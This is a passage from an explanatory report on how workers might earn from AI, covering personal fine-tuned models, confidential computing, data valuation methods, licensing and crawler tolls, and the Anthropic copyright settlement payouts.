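The most useful experiment would give workers the same model with either an ordinary interface or one designed to draw on their judgement, and repeat the test with each new model. Drago and Laine are right that design can extend the period in which human work adds value if the second interface raises the human contribution by several points and this advantage lasts for two or three generations of models. If the next model alone outperforms the team each time, Greenblatt is right that the effort was hardly worth it.

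When people correct an AI's work, their corrections can become training data. Developers could test how much this adds to AI capabilities by training one model with the corrections and another without them, then comparing how well each performs without human help. If the model trained on corrections did much better, that would mean collaborative tools help to train their users' replacements, unless workers can keep their corrections to themselves. A small difference would remove much of Greenblatt's objection.

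Firms' purchases would help to settle whether markets undersupply these tools. If firms choose teams of people and AI wherever those teams produce more, there is no shortage to correct. If they automate well-paid work even where a team would produce more, the market failure that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is real. Current usage data are too crude to show which is happening. Kulveit and colleagues cite the Anthropic Economic Index, which in 2026 classified 52% of tasks people did with Anthropic's AI as augmenting human work, up from 47% a year earlier. These figures describe how people use the AI but don't show whether it would have done better alone.

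The cost of the last few points of accuracy may matter more than how the tools are designed. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses the cheapest level of AI accuracy, which can mean no automation, a mixture of people and AI, or full automation. If going from 95% to 99% accuracy costs more than paying people to handle the difficult cases, the firm keeps those people without any encouragement. If general models reach 99% at little extra cost, the firm does not keep them, and a well-designed interface gives it no reason to.

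## Personal models trained on a worker's own knowledge

When a worker corrects an AI system's mistakes, whoever records the corrections can use them to train a system that works with less of her help. A personal model would let her keep that knowledge and charge for it. She, or a firm working for her, would make one by fine-tuning an existing AI model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. For instance, a boiler engineer could fine-tune a model on twenty years of job notes and charge other repair firms to consult it.

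### Why private knowledge might keep its value

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners do badly because nobody can gather all the knowledge an economy runs on. That knowledge is scattered among many people and keeps changing, such as which supplier is about to run late. Drago and Laine apply his argument to AI in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025). They expect models trained on the internet to offer a bland average of what people have written, and they think an AI company could collect the rest of people's knowledge only by recording almost everyone. In their view, what workers learn on the job would therefore stay scarce, so workers could earn money from it. Drago and Laine have a stake in this view, since they founded Workshop Labs, a company that set out to build personal models.

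They call such knowledge tacit, but the word covers two different things. A customer list is merely private, and anyone who has it can easily write it down, copy it or put it into a model. A mechanic's ability to hear that a pump is failing is hard to put into words, which makes it hard to copy and just as hard to turn into training data.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay by Thinking Machines, which makes tools for customising AI, suggests that AI can improve without people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has several goals at once and keeps learning what works in her particular shop. A personal model should therefore be more useful in trades like hers than in work that follows published rules.

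Even scarce knowledge earns only what it adds to the best alternative. The most that the owner of a personal model can earn on a batch of work is

profit ≤ *k* − *g* − *c*

where *k* is the value that her knowledge adds, *g* is the value she loses if her starting model is worse than the best one available, and *c* is how much more her model costs to run than customers would pay for the best general model.

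Suppose the best general model correctly diagnoses 80 out of 100 boiler faults. The engineer starts with a free model that gets 75 right, and training it on her notes raises that to 87. Each extra correct diagnosis saves a customer $50 by avoiding a wasted visit, and her model costs $40 more to run per hundred diagnoses than the general one. Per hundred diagnoses, her notes add $600 (*k*), the general model's lead over the free one is worth $250 (*g*), and she can earn up to $310. If the general model improves to 85 while hers stays at 87, she can earn at most $60.

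### From a worker's files to a paid service

Someone first has to collect the data. Workshop Labs designed its product, Garden, to learn from a user's emails, documents and calendar, and to keep updating as new data arrived. These sources only record what people wrote down, so they miss most of what a mechanic can tell by ear. Recording workers' choices can capture some of the rest. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which one the user preferred. A boiler engineer could pick the better of two diagnoses without being able to explain why. However, this method trains the model to give answers the user likes, which may not be the ones that fix the customer's boiler.

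Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If it adjusted all of them, each owner would need a full copy of a very large model. A common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each table of parameters *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, training sets only 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Thousands of owners can share one copy of the base model and each keep a small file.

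For small models, this training can happen on a phone. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a server first trains the model on the general task, using data that no single device holds, and the phone then trains it on its owner's history. The private data never has to leave the phone, but a model with three billion parameters is hundreds of times smaller than the largest models anyone can download and run.

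The owner can earn money by selling the model's answers while keeping the model itself. She can then raise her price or stop selling, which is harder once she has handed her data to someone else. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) makes this the main economic argument for user-specific models, because working with a person would be the only way to get access to that person's model. He adds that owners would need protection against theft. Encryption can protect the model file, but a customer who saves thousands of answers can train a rival model on them, so every sale gives away a little of the owner's knowledge.

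### Hiding the data from the machine's operator

Most people would have to rent processors to run a large personal model, and the operator of a rented machine can normally read its memory. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the technology in detail. For the boiler engineer, it would work like this:

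1. The processor encrypts everything the protected area stores in main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. The operator's software can move the data around but cannot read it.
2. While the protected area starts up, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. The engineer's computer sends a random number and asks for a report. The processor returns the hash and the random number, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report.
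4. Her computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software she expects. If both are right, it opens an encrypted connection into the protected area and sends her notes.

Engineers call the exchange in the last two steps remote attestation. The graphics processors that do most of an AI model's arithmetic must also attest, and they exchange encrypted data with the main processor.

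Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. A program written to send the engineer's notes to a competitor would still produce a valid report. Someone she trusts must read the source code and confirm that it builds into the software with that hash. The hash must also cover every setting that affects the program's behavior. Gloria Z reports that gaps of this kind were a major concern when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system.

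The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers have extracted secrets by exploiting shortcuts that make processors faster, and by changing a chip's voltage to cause errors that reveal them. Someone with physical access to the machine can tap the connections between its processor and memory. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could, in principle, forge reports that an unprotected machine is secure.

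Gloria Z focuses mainly on governments that might cheat on an AI treaty. These governments would have far more reason to mount such attacks than a hosting company that wanted one engineer's job notes, but a data centre holding a million personal models would be a more tempting target.

### Silo and the price of privacy

Workshop Labs built its private training system, Silo, with Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) mention working with Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of confidential computing while training Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Private fine-tuning is therefore possible for very large models, which have to run on many processors at once.

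Their own tests of June 2026 used other models. They ran each job with and without the protection:

| Model and processors | Training method | Loss of training speed | Extra machine time for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | All parameters | 18.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | All parameters | 21.0% | 27% |

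The protection slows the transfer of data and commands between processors but hardly slows arithmetic inside a graphics processor. LoRA does less arithmetic per transfer, so it loses a larger share of its speed. Most personal models would probably use LoRA, so the higher losses would apply to them.

The slowdown from the protection varies much more when a model answers questions. With software that Tinfoil had not adapted to the protection, the delay between tokens rose by 118% when Kimi K2.6 handled one short request at a time and by 49% when it handled 32 long requests at once. On a smaller model, adapted software cut the overhead to about 1% in the best case. A personal model with few customers would often handle one request at a time and so face the larger slowdown. Its host could reduce the slowdown by serving many owners together from one shared base model, but software would then have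 to keep each owner's data separate inside the protected area.

Tinfoil sells private AI services, which gives it a reason to understate the overhead. Even so, its figures show a much larger overhead than the "nearly identical throughput" advertised by the chip maker NVIDIA would suggest. Most of the figures come from a single run in each mode, so small differences between them mean little. The overhead is unlikely to make personal models unprofitable. If privacy added another $40 per hundred diagnoses, the boiler engineer could still earn up to $270.

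Raffel reports that Thinking Machines acquired Workshop Labs, and he was not sure whether its team was still working on personal models. In its essay, Thinking Machines promises tools that let people train a model's parameters, but its discussion of ownership is mostly about organisations. Phala's *Private Training* advertises a similar service, fine-tuning on sealed data. Its examples of private data are health records, customer records and internal documents, which usually belong to institutions. The technology for a worker's private model exists, but the firms selling it seem to expect other firms to buy it.

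### Where a good base model could come from

#### Open weights

An open-weight model gives its user the most control, because no supplier can withdraw or change it. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raffel puts the lag at around six months, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in an essay dated June 2025 but evidently updated in 2026. His example is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that runs on a good laptop and scores about as well on that firm's index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about seven months earlier.

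The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.7 times as long. Raffel expects open-weight models to become good enough for most work whatever happens to the gap. That would make a personal model useful to its owner, but customers would still compare it with the best model they could rent.

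The supply of open-weight models is also uncertain. Companies with large budgets, many of them Chinese, train the best ones and give them away. Raffel worries that they will do so less often as costs rise, and he wants governments to pay for more public models.

#### Local hardware

An owner who runs the model at home doesn't need a trusted execution environment, because she is the operator. The main limit on speed is usually how fast her computer can read its memory. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. At four bits per parameter, the computer reads about 1.5 gigabytes per token, so a laptop that reads 150 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 100 tokens a second.

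The largest models need much more memory. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, described how another developer ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It produced 15 tokens a second, so a 3,500-token answer took almost four minutes. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). At four bits each, the parameters would fill at least 1.4 terabytes, which would barely fit on three of these computers.

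Home hardware is improving, but so is the hardware in data centres. As *The Intelligence Curse* points out, data centres can also run AI more cheaply because they pool requests from many users. A computer that serves one engineer's customers would sit idle for much of the day.

#### Access to closed models

Ryan Greenblatt proposes in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* that governments require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models deeply. Beyond writing prompts, customers could retrain all the parameters, choose their own training objectives and add new components. Inspectors would check that each company offered this access. In a stricter version, companies would hand their models to secure third parties, which would provide the access. Greenblatt compares the scheme to telecoms rules that separate ownership of a network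 from the services that run on it. He would keep a filter against uses such as bioweapons, but would otherwise stop companies from controlling customers through their terms of service.

This would remove *g* for the boiler engineer. If her notes helped the best model as much as they helped the free one, the most she could earn would rise from $310 to $560 per hundred diagnoses. But if only one company supplied the best model, it could charge her nearly all of the $560. The rule would therefore need either several competing suppliers or a limit on fees.

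The company could also see her notes unless the training ran in a trusted execution environment, which could hide the company's parameters from her as well. Such environments make the proposal more practical than it would have been a few years ago.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that access to fine-tuning changes neither. Another replied that fine-tuning access could reduce those profits if competition pushed down its price. Greenblatt wants the access mainly to support AI representatives, and he doubts that local data would give anyone much of an advantage.

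### Fine-tuning or a longer prompt

The engineer would not need to train a model if she could get the same results by pasting her notes into a prompt. A prompt has limited space, so systems that work this way usually use retrieval, in which software searches her records and adds the few most relevant ones to each question.

The most direct comparison favours retrieval over fine-tuning. In 2024, Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani tested both on seven tasks, such as writing headlines in a particular author's style and predicting how a customer would rate a product. Compared with a model given no information about the user, retrieval improved results by an average of 14.9%, LoRA fine-tuning by 1.1%, and the two combined by 16.0%. Fine-tuning helped more for users with longer histories, which suits a worker with twenty years of records. However, these tasks mostly measure style and taste, and the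 models are now old, so a test of professional knowledge with newer models might give different results.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds no single best technique. Training a model for each user takes a lot of data, costs more than retrieval and can make the model copy the quirks of a few examples. Retrieval works only as well as the search behind it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical comparison, also treats fine-tuning as more expensive than in-context learning, but with a more lasting effect. Thinking Machines makes the stronger claim that prompts change a model's surface behavior and leave its deeper habits in place, but it offers no measurements.

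If most of the benefit comes from retrieval, the private collection of records is the asset worth protecting. The engineer could keep it in a database and send the relevant entries to the best closed model with each question. She would no longer lose *g*, but the model's developer would see the entries unless it ran the model in a trusted execution environment. Without that protection, the developer could see most of what she knows over thousands of questions.

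### Who has knowledge worth selling

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, suggests that experts' unwritten knowledge is valuable and that a model can learn it. The economists followed about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% for the least skilled and newest, but it hardly helped the most skilled. The economists think this is because the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else.

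This supports half of Drago and Laine's premise, because the best agents had knowledge that a general model lacked, and it was worth money. But the employer already had the conversations, so it didn't need cameras on street corners to collect that knowledge. Many office workers are in the same position because their employers already store their emails, calls and documents.

The law often favors the employer as well. In the United States, employers generally own the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. English courts have long let people who change jobs take their general skill and knowledge with them, but not their old employer's trade secrets. A fine-tuned model mixes the two in the same parameters, and there is no reliable way to remove only the secrets, so an employer could challenge the whole model. Self-employed people such as boiler engineers, translators and consultants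 have a much stronger claim to their records, although clients may have rights over some of those records.

Another objection in the discussion of Greenblatt's post is that most people have little personal data that would make an AI work much better, beyond what could go in a prompt. Rudolf Laine replied to the post that aligning a model with one user probably does require fine-tuning. But his reply is about how well a model can act for its owner, not whether strangers would pay for what she knows. A fair test would have customers choose blind between a personal model and the best general model at the same price. It would also include the general model with whatever documents the customers already had. *k* is a guess until someone runs this test for several trades.

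Even valuable knowledge may provide a living for only a few people, because a model can answer any number of customers at once. An engineer can visit perhaps five boilers a day, so a town needs many engineers, including average ones. Suppose the first engineer's notes raise the free model's score to 87, and a second engineer's notes raise it to 84. If the two models cost the same to run, customers will pay the first engineer at most $150 more per hundred diagnoses, and the second cannot earn anything above her costs. If the models were equally good, competition would push both engineers' profits towards zero. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that tools of this kind may widen the gap between the most successful people and everyone else. Knowledge that differs from place to place would spread the income more widely, because the best model for one town would not be the best for the next.

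Local knowledge also goes out of date. That protects its owner from a company that copies it once, but she has to keep learning. An engineer who lives on her model's earnings and stops visiting boilers will have nothing to teach it about those released next year.

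## Paying people for the data that AI systems use

Few people could live on what a personal model earns, but almost everyone who has written online has helped to train other people's models. AI companies could pay them for their data. This would require a way to value each person's data, a way to stop companies from taking it for free, and someone to pass on the money. Engineers have made progress on the first two, but payments so far are small compared with a wage.

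### From "data as labour" to licensing deals

In 2018, the economists Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and two co-authors asked whether society should treat data as labour. Technology companies treated it as a by-product of their services that they could collect and keep. *Data Leverage* (2020) recounts that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that people who produce data are doing work and should receive something for it. Weyl and the lawyer Eric Posner proposed "data unions" to negotiate for them. By 2019, according to *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), some political leaders supported "data dividends", which would share a company's profits with the people whose data it uses.

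*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises the writer Vi Hart's argument that a basic income would not be enough. Hart argued that AI depends on data that people supply, often without knowing it, and that a basic income would support those people but still let companies treat their contribution as worthless.

In the market that has since developed, payments go mostly to companies. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies in a year. The writers get a share only if their contracts entitle them to one.

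### What one person's data adds

Data valuation methods estimate how much a piece of data contributed to a model's performance or output. The simplest is the leave-one-out value. A developer trains a model on everyone's data, trains another without one person's data, and compares the two:

leave-one-out value of *i* = v(N) − v(N without *i*)

Here *N* is the full group of contributors, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the data of a group *S*.

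Suppose A and B hold the same data, which is worth 60 to an AI company whether one or both of them provide it. C holds different data, which adds 30, so all the data together is worth 90. Without A, the total would still be 90 because B has the same data, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. B's is also 0, and C's is 30. The three values add up to only 30, even though the data is worth 90.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this problem. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

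| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

For *n* contributors, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of people in the group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group joins before *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds.

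Neither method gives the price that a company would pay. If A asks for 30, B can offer the same data for 20, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero. The argument for collective bargaining over data is that if A and B refuse to sell separately, the company loses 60 by turning them down. If the company kept half of that amount and A and B shared the other half equally, they would get 15 each.

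Such an alliance is easy to break. If a thousand people hold the same data, each has a Shapley value of 0.06, and one person who secretly sells gives the company all the data that the other 999 are withholding.

### Measuring contributions to a large model

Leave-one-out valuation takes one extra training run per contributor, which is too expensive for a large model with hundreds of thousands of contributors. Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on the data from every possible group of contributors, which means over a million models for just 20 contributors. Developers can train fewer models by sampling only some of the orders in which contributors' data could be added. A newer variant, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates contributions within a single training run.

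Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model:

influence of *d* on *q* = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(q) is the model's error on a question *q*, and L(d) is its error on a training document *d*. The gradient, ∇, lists how much the error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If the same changes reduce both errors, training on the document probably helped the model answer the question. The Hessian, *H*, is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the training error changes as the parameters change. For a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

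Even with a good approximation, scoring a full training set means computing a gradient for every document, which takes roughly as much arithmetic as one pass of training. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several such methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using only four data-centre processors. However, each run scored 512 passages (about a quarter of a million tokens), and developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

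To test accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a small set of passages. They repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. Their best method's scores had a correlation of 0.845 with the real changes in the model's errors. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the test doesn't show whether the method would be as accurate on a model like Kimi K3, which has over 20,000 times as many parameters.

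*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) traces the effect of each example through the entire training run. In the GPT-2 test by Liu and colleagues, this method was about as accurate as the best one, with a correlation of 0.833. In Ilyas and Engstrom's own experiments, it predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly, while other methods' predictions often had a correlation below 0.4. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the underlying calculation takes about as much computation as training the model. A company might be able to afford that once a year to value everyone's contribution to overall performance, but to divide the fee for each answer among its contributors, it would have to repeat the calculation for every answer.

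MAGIC was less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. This matters for a data union, which would threaten to withdraw a lot of data at once. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member. For A and B, that sum would be 0 + 0, but the company would lose 60.

#### When many people wrote the same thing

Repeated information also makes it hard to trace an answer to its sources. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents they supplied. They then tested whether valuation methods could find the documents containing each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of them. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell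 from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

Part of the problem is that the standard calculation multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, only 1% of the contribution remains. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of the right documents that the methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Simple word matching also did well, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

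These improvements may make valuation good enough to divide a fund among a few hundred large archives. Paying individuals by score would be riskier. If documents that imitate questions can mislead the method, people will write them to collect money. Contributors also could not check whether their payment was too low, because retraining a large model costs too much.

### Licences, tolls and cooperatives

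Most payment systems in use avoid these problems by charging for access to data or by dividing money according to a simple count. A benchmark for whether the payments are adequate as income is the median annual pay of a full-time US worker, about $62,000.

#### Machine-readable licences

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard format in which a website can publish its terms for AI companies. According to UBC Wiki, the terms can include a charge for each visit by a crawler (a program that collects web pages), a subscription, or a payment each time an AI model refers to the content. They can also differ by use, so a site might let search engines index an article for free but charge for training on it.

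RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in January 2026, claims support from more than 1,500 organisations. Those it names include Reddit, the Associated Press and *The Guardian*, but no leading AI developer. Publishing a price earns these organisations nothing if AI developers ignore it. When the standard launched, TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025) identified whether AI developers would take part as the open question.

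#### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare can refuse to deliver a page until the crawler's operator pays. Its Pay Per Crawl system, which has been in a private trial since July 2025, works like this:

1. A crawler that Cloudflare can identify requests a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with a standard web code, 402, which means "Payment Required", and the site's price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay.
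4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site's owner.

*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives a sample price of $0.002 per page for training. At that price, a site would need 31 million paid requests a year to earn $62,000. A personal blog with 500 pages would earn $240 a year if 20 companies each bought every page once a month, a generous assumption for a blog that rarely changes.

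In July 2026, Cloudflare began replacing this system with Pay Per Use, which pays when content appears in an answer. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, explains that an AI company may collect a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or collect it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is testing Pay Per Use with two AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Cloudflare calls this an experiment and has not published how much site owners have received. Pay Per Use is easier to run than data valuation because a search system can record which pages it retrieved, but it doesn't cover what a model learned in training.

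Chowdhury proposes an open alternative that would work on any web server. A crawler would sign a statement of who operates it and how the page will be used, and the server would return a signed receipt with the page. His test version adds less than a thousandth of a second to each request. But a company could declare that it wants a page for search and then train AI on it, and Chowdhury accepts that no web protocol can prevent this. The receipts would at least give a publisher evidence if it went to court.

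#### Selling together

Collective licences spare AI companies from negotiating with millions of people. Music societies have long sold radio stations a single licence for all their members' songs and divided the money according to what the stations played. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) calls for a similar system for AI training, with royalties for creative workers. However, a model doesn't record which works it draws on, so a society must either trust a valuation method or pay by a cruder measure, such as the number of works. In 2025 STIM, a Swedish music society, launched a licence for AI companies that relies on software to trace generated music back to its members' songs. Yu and colleagues ran their tests on text, but the results suggest that STIM should check how well the software works on similar songs.

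A data cooperative goes further because its members control it. They pool their data, or the right to license it, and the cooperative sets terms, negotiates with buyers and distributes the money. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) compares this to a labour union. Driver's Seat, a cooperative of US ride-hailing drivers, pooled trip records so that its members could see what they really earned per hour. There is little public evidence that AI developers have paid cooperatives substantial sums.

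A data cooperative has the most bargaining power when its members keep producing new data that they can withhold. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, can stop sharing data about future trips. Novelists have less power over books that AI companies have already copied, because they cannot take them back.

### Which crawlers obey

Since 1994, site owners have used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone, but crawlers can ignore the request. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's standards body, IPTC, found that 41.3% of sites barred the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web many developers use for training.

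The evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found major AI crawlers generally obeyed the file. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues watched 130 self-identified bots on Duke University websites for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

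TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, found that 30% of visits by AI bots in late 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules, Digiday reports. TollBit also measured AI page fetchers, which open a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of those identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had closed to them, according to PPC Land (2026). The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that compliance improved.

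The disagreement is partly about which visits robots.txt covers. OpenAI and Perplexity say that it may not apply when a user's question triggers the visit, and Google says that fetchers triggered by users generally ignore it. Anthropic says all its bots obey it. TollBit counts every visit to a closed page as a violation, whatever the company's policy.

Cloudflare can block a crawler outright, and more than a fifth of the web uses its network. For sites that have joined since 15 September 2026, it blocks AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising. Companies can still disguise their crawlers as ordinary visitors. In 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had blocked its declared one.

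Sites that refuse access can also lose visitors. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, and Chowdhury reports that its search engine supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits. A site that blocks this crawler to keep its content from Google's AI therefore risks losing most of those visits. Small publishers have little bargaining power unless many of them refuse together.

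### A record settlement, divided up

The best-documented payment to authors came from a lawsuit over Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate libraries. In July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion settlement fund (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026), the largest sum anyone has recovered in a copyright case.

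Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), on a blog that tracks the publishing business, sets out the arithmetic. After lawyers' fees and other costs, about $1.378 billion is left for 440,490 works:

$1,377,538,692 / 440,490 ≈ $3,127 per work

If a publisher still holds the rights, the author normally splits the payment equally with it and receives $1,564 per book. That is about 2.5% of a $62,000 annual wage. An author would need about 40 eligible books to make up one year's wage, and the payment is made only once.

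The money means more to people who earn little from writing. In a survey by the Authors Guild, a US writers' association, full-time authors earned a median of $10,000 from their books in 2022, and $1,564 would be about 16% of that. They may wait some time for it, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and by early September 2026 three parties had filed appeals, at least one of which could cause a long delay.

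The settlement also excluded many of the people whose work Anthropic copied. The pirate libraries contained millions of books, but the court's list covered only 482,460 works, all of which had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners claimed 91.3% of the listed works, so a payment system can reach most rights holders when it has a good register of them. No such register exists for forum posts, emails or recordings of people at work.

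The settlement also does not set a price for training. The judge had earlier held that AI companies may train on books they buy legally (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Under that ruling, a company could buy one copy of each book and owe its author only the ordinary royalty. The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce or what the company does in future.

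Voluntary deals have paid similar amounts. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI training licence, or about $833 a year. At that rate, an author would need to license about 74 books to earn $62,000 a year.

Larger payments would not solve the problem if too many people had to share them. Suppose AI companies earned $500 billion a year and paid a tenth of it for data. That would be $50 each for a billion people who have written online, or $50,000 each for one million people. Data payments could therefore support a profession that produces data AI companies badly need, but they could not replace wages for most of the population. Equal payments to everyone would need a different source of money and a different justification, which a later section discusses.

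### Data that companies can do without

As in the example of A and B, an ordinary article or photograph earns so little because AI companies can usually find another one that serves the same purpose. Copyright does not change this, because it protects how an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself. A company that cannot license one newspaper's report of an election can learn the result from another newspaper.

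Synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, further limits the price. If the company in the example can generate a substitute for A and B's data at a cost of 15, A and B cannot charge more than 15 for it, even if they sell together. The wage ceiling described earlier arises for the same reason.

Synthetic data works best where software can check it. A program can run generated code or verify a mathematical proof, but it cannot find out what happened yesterday from a generated news report. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation trains mainly on the output of the last. Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human data alongside the synthetic data avoids this. Developers therefore still need human data, but they may not need much more of the kinds they already have.

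A data union also cannot withdraw what existing models have learned. Developers have no reliable way to make a large model forget one person's contribution without retraining it, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Suppose A and B's old data is worth 60, and each year's updates add 6. Once a model has learned the old data, A and B can withhold only the updates. Data unions would have had more bargaining power before developers trained the first large models, but they still have some wherever knowledge goes out of date quickly.

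### Money that stops at the publisher

Even when an AI company pays, the money may not reach the people who did the work. By default, the settlement splits the payment for each title equally between publisher and author, at about $1,500 each. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has 14,087 titles on the settlement list, so its half would come to about $21 million, while an author with one title would get about $1,500. This split is more generous to authors than many royalty contracts, but the large sums go to whoever owns a large catalogue.

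Authors at least have contracts that mention their rights. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts. About 73 million people used Reddit each day at the time, so an equal split would have given each of them 82 cents a year. The users who wrote the posts got nothing. Employees are in a similar position because their employers generally own what they write at work. A licence that protects an employer's archive may strengthen the firm without helping the staff who wrote the material.

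A payment protocol could divide the money automatically if the file that stated the price also named the contributors and their shares. Getting publishers to agree to those shares is harder. Workers could demand them in a union contract, and a legislature could make them a condition of licensing.

### Paying experts to record their work

AI companies pay individuals well for some kinds of data. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models to train AI to do junior bankers' work. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said that month that more than 30,000 people were working through it and together earning over $1.5 million a day. This averages about $50 a day each, since many of them work only a few hours.

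These payments come closest to what Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues had in mind, because people know they are producing data and are paid for it. They can also harm other people in the same occupation. If 100 bankers each earn $15,000 for recording how they do their work, and the resulting AI cuts the pay of 100,000 junior bankers by $1,000 a year, the 100 gain $1.5 million once while the junior bankers lose $100 million every year. Each of the 100 still comes out ahead for the first 15 years, even if his own pay falls. Refusing would not protect his pay, because the company could hire someone else to make the recordings.

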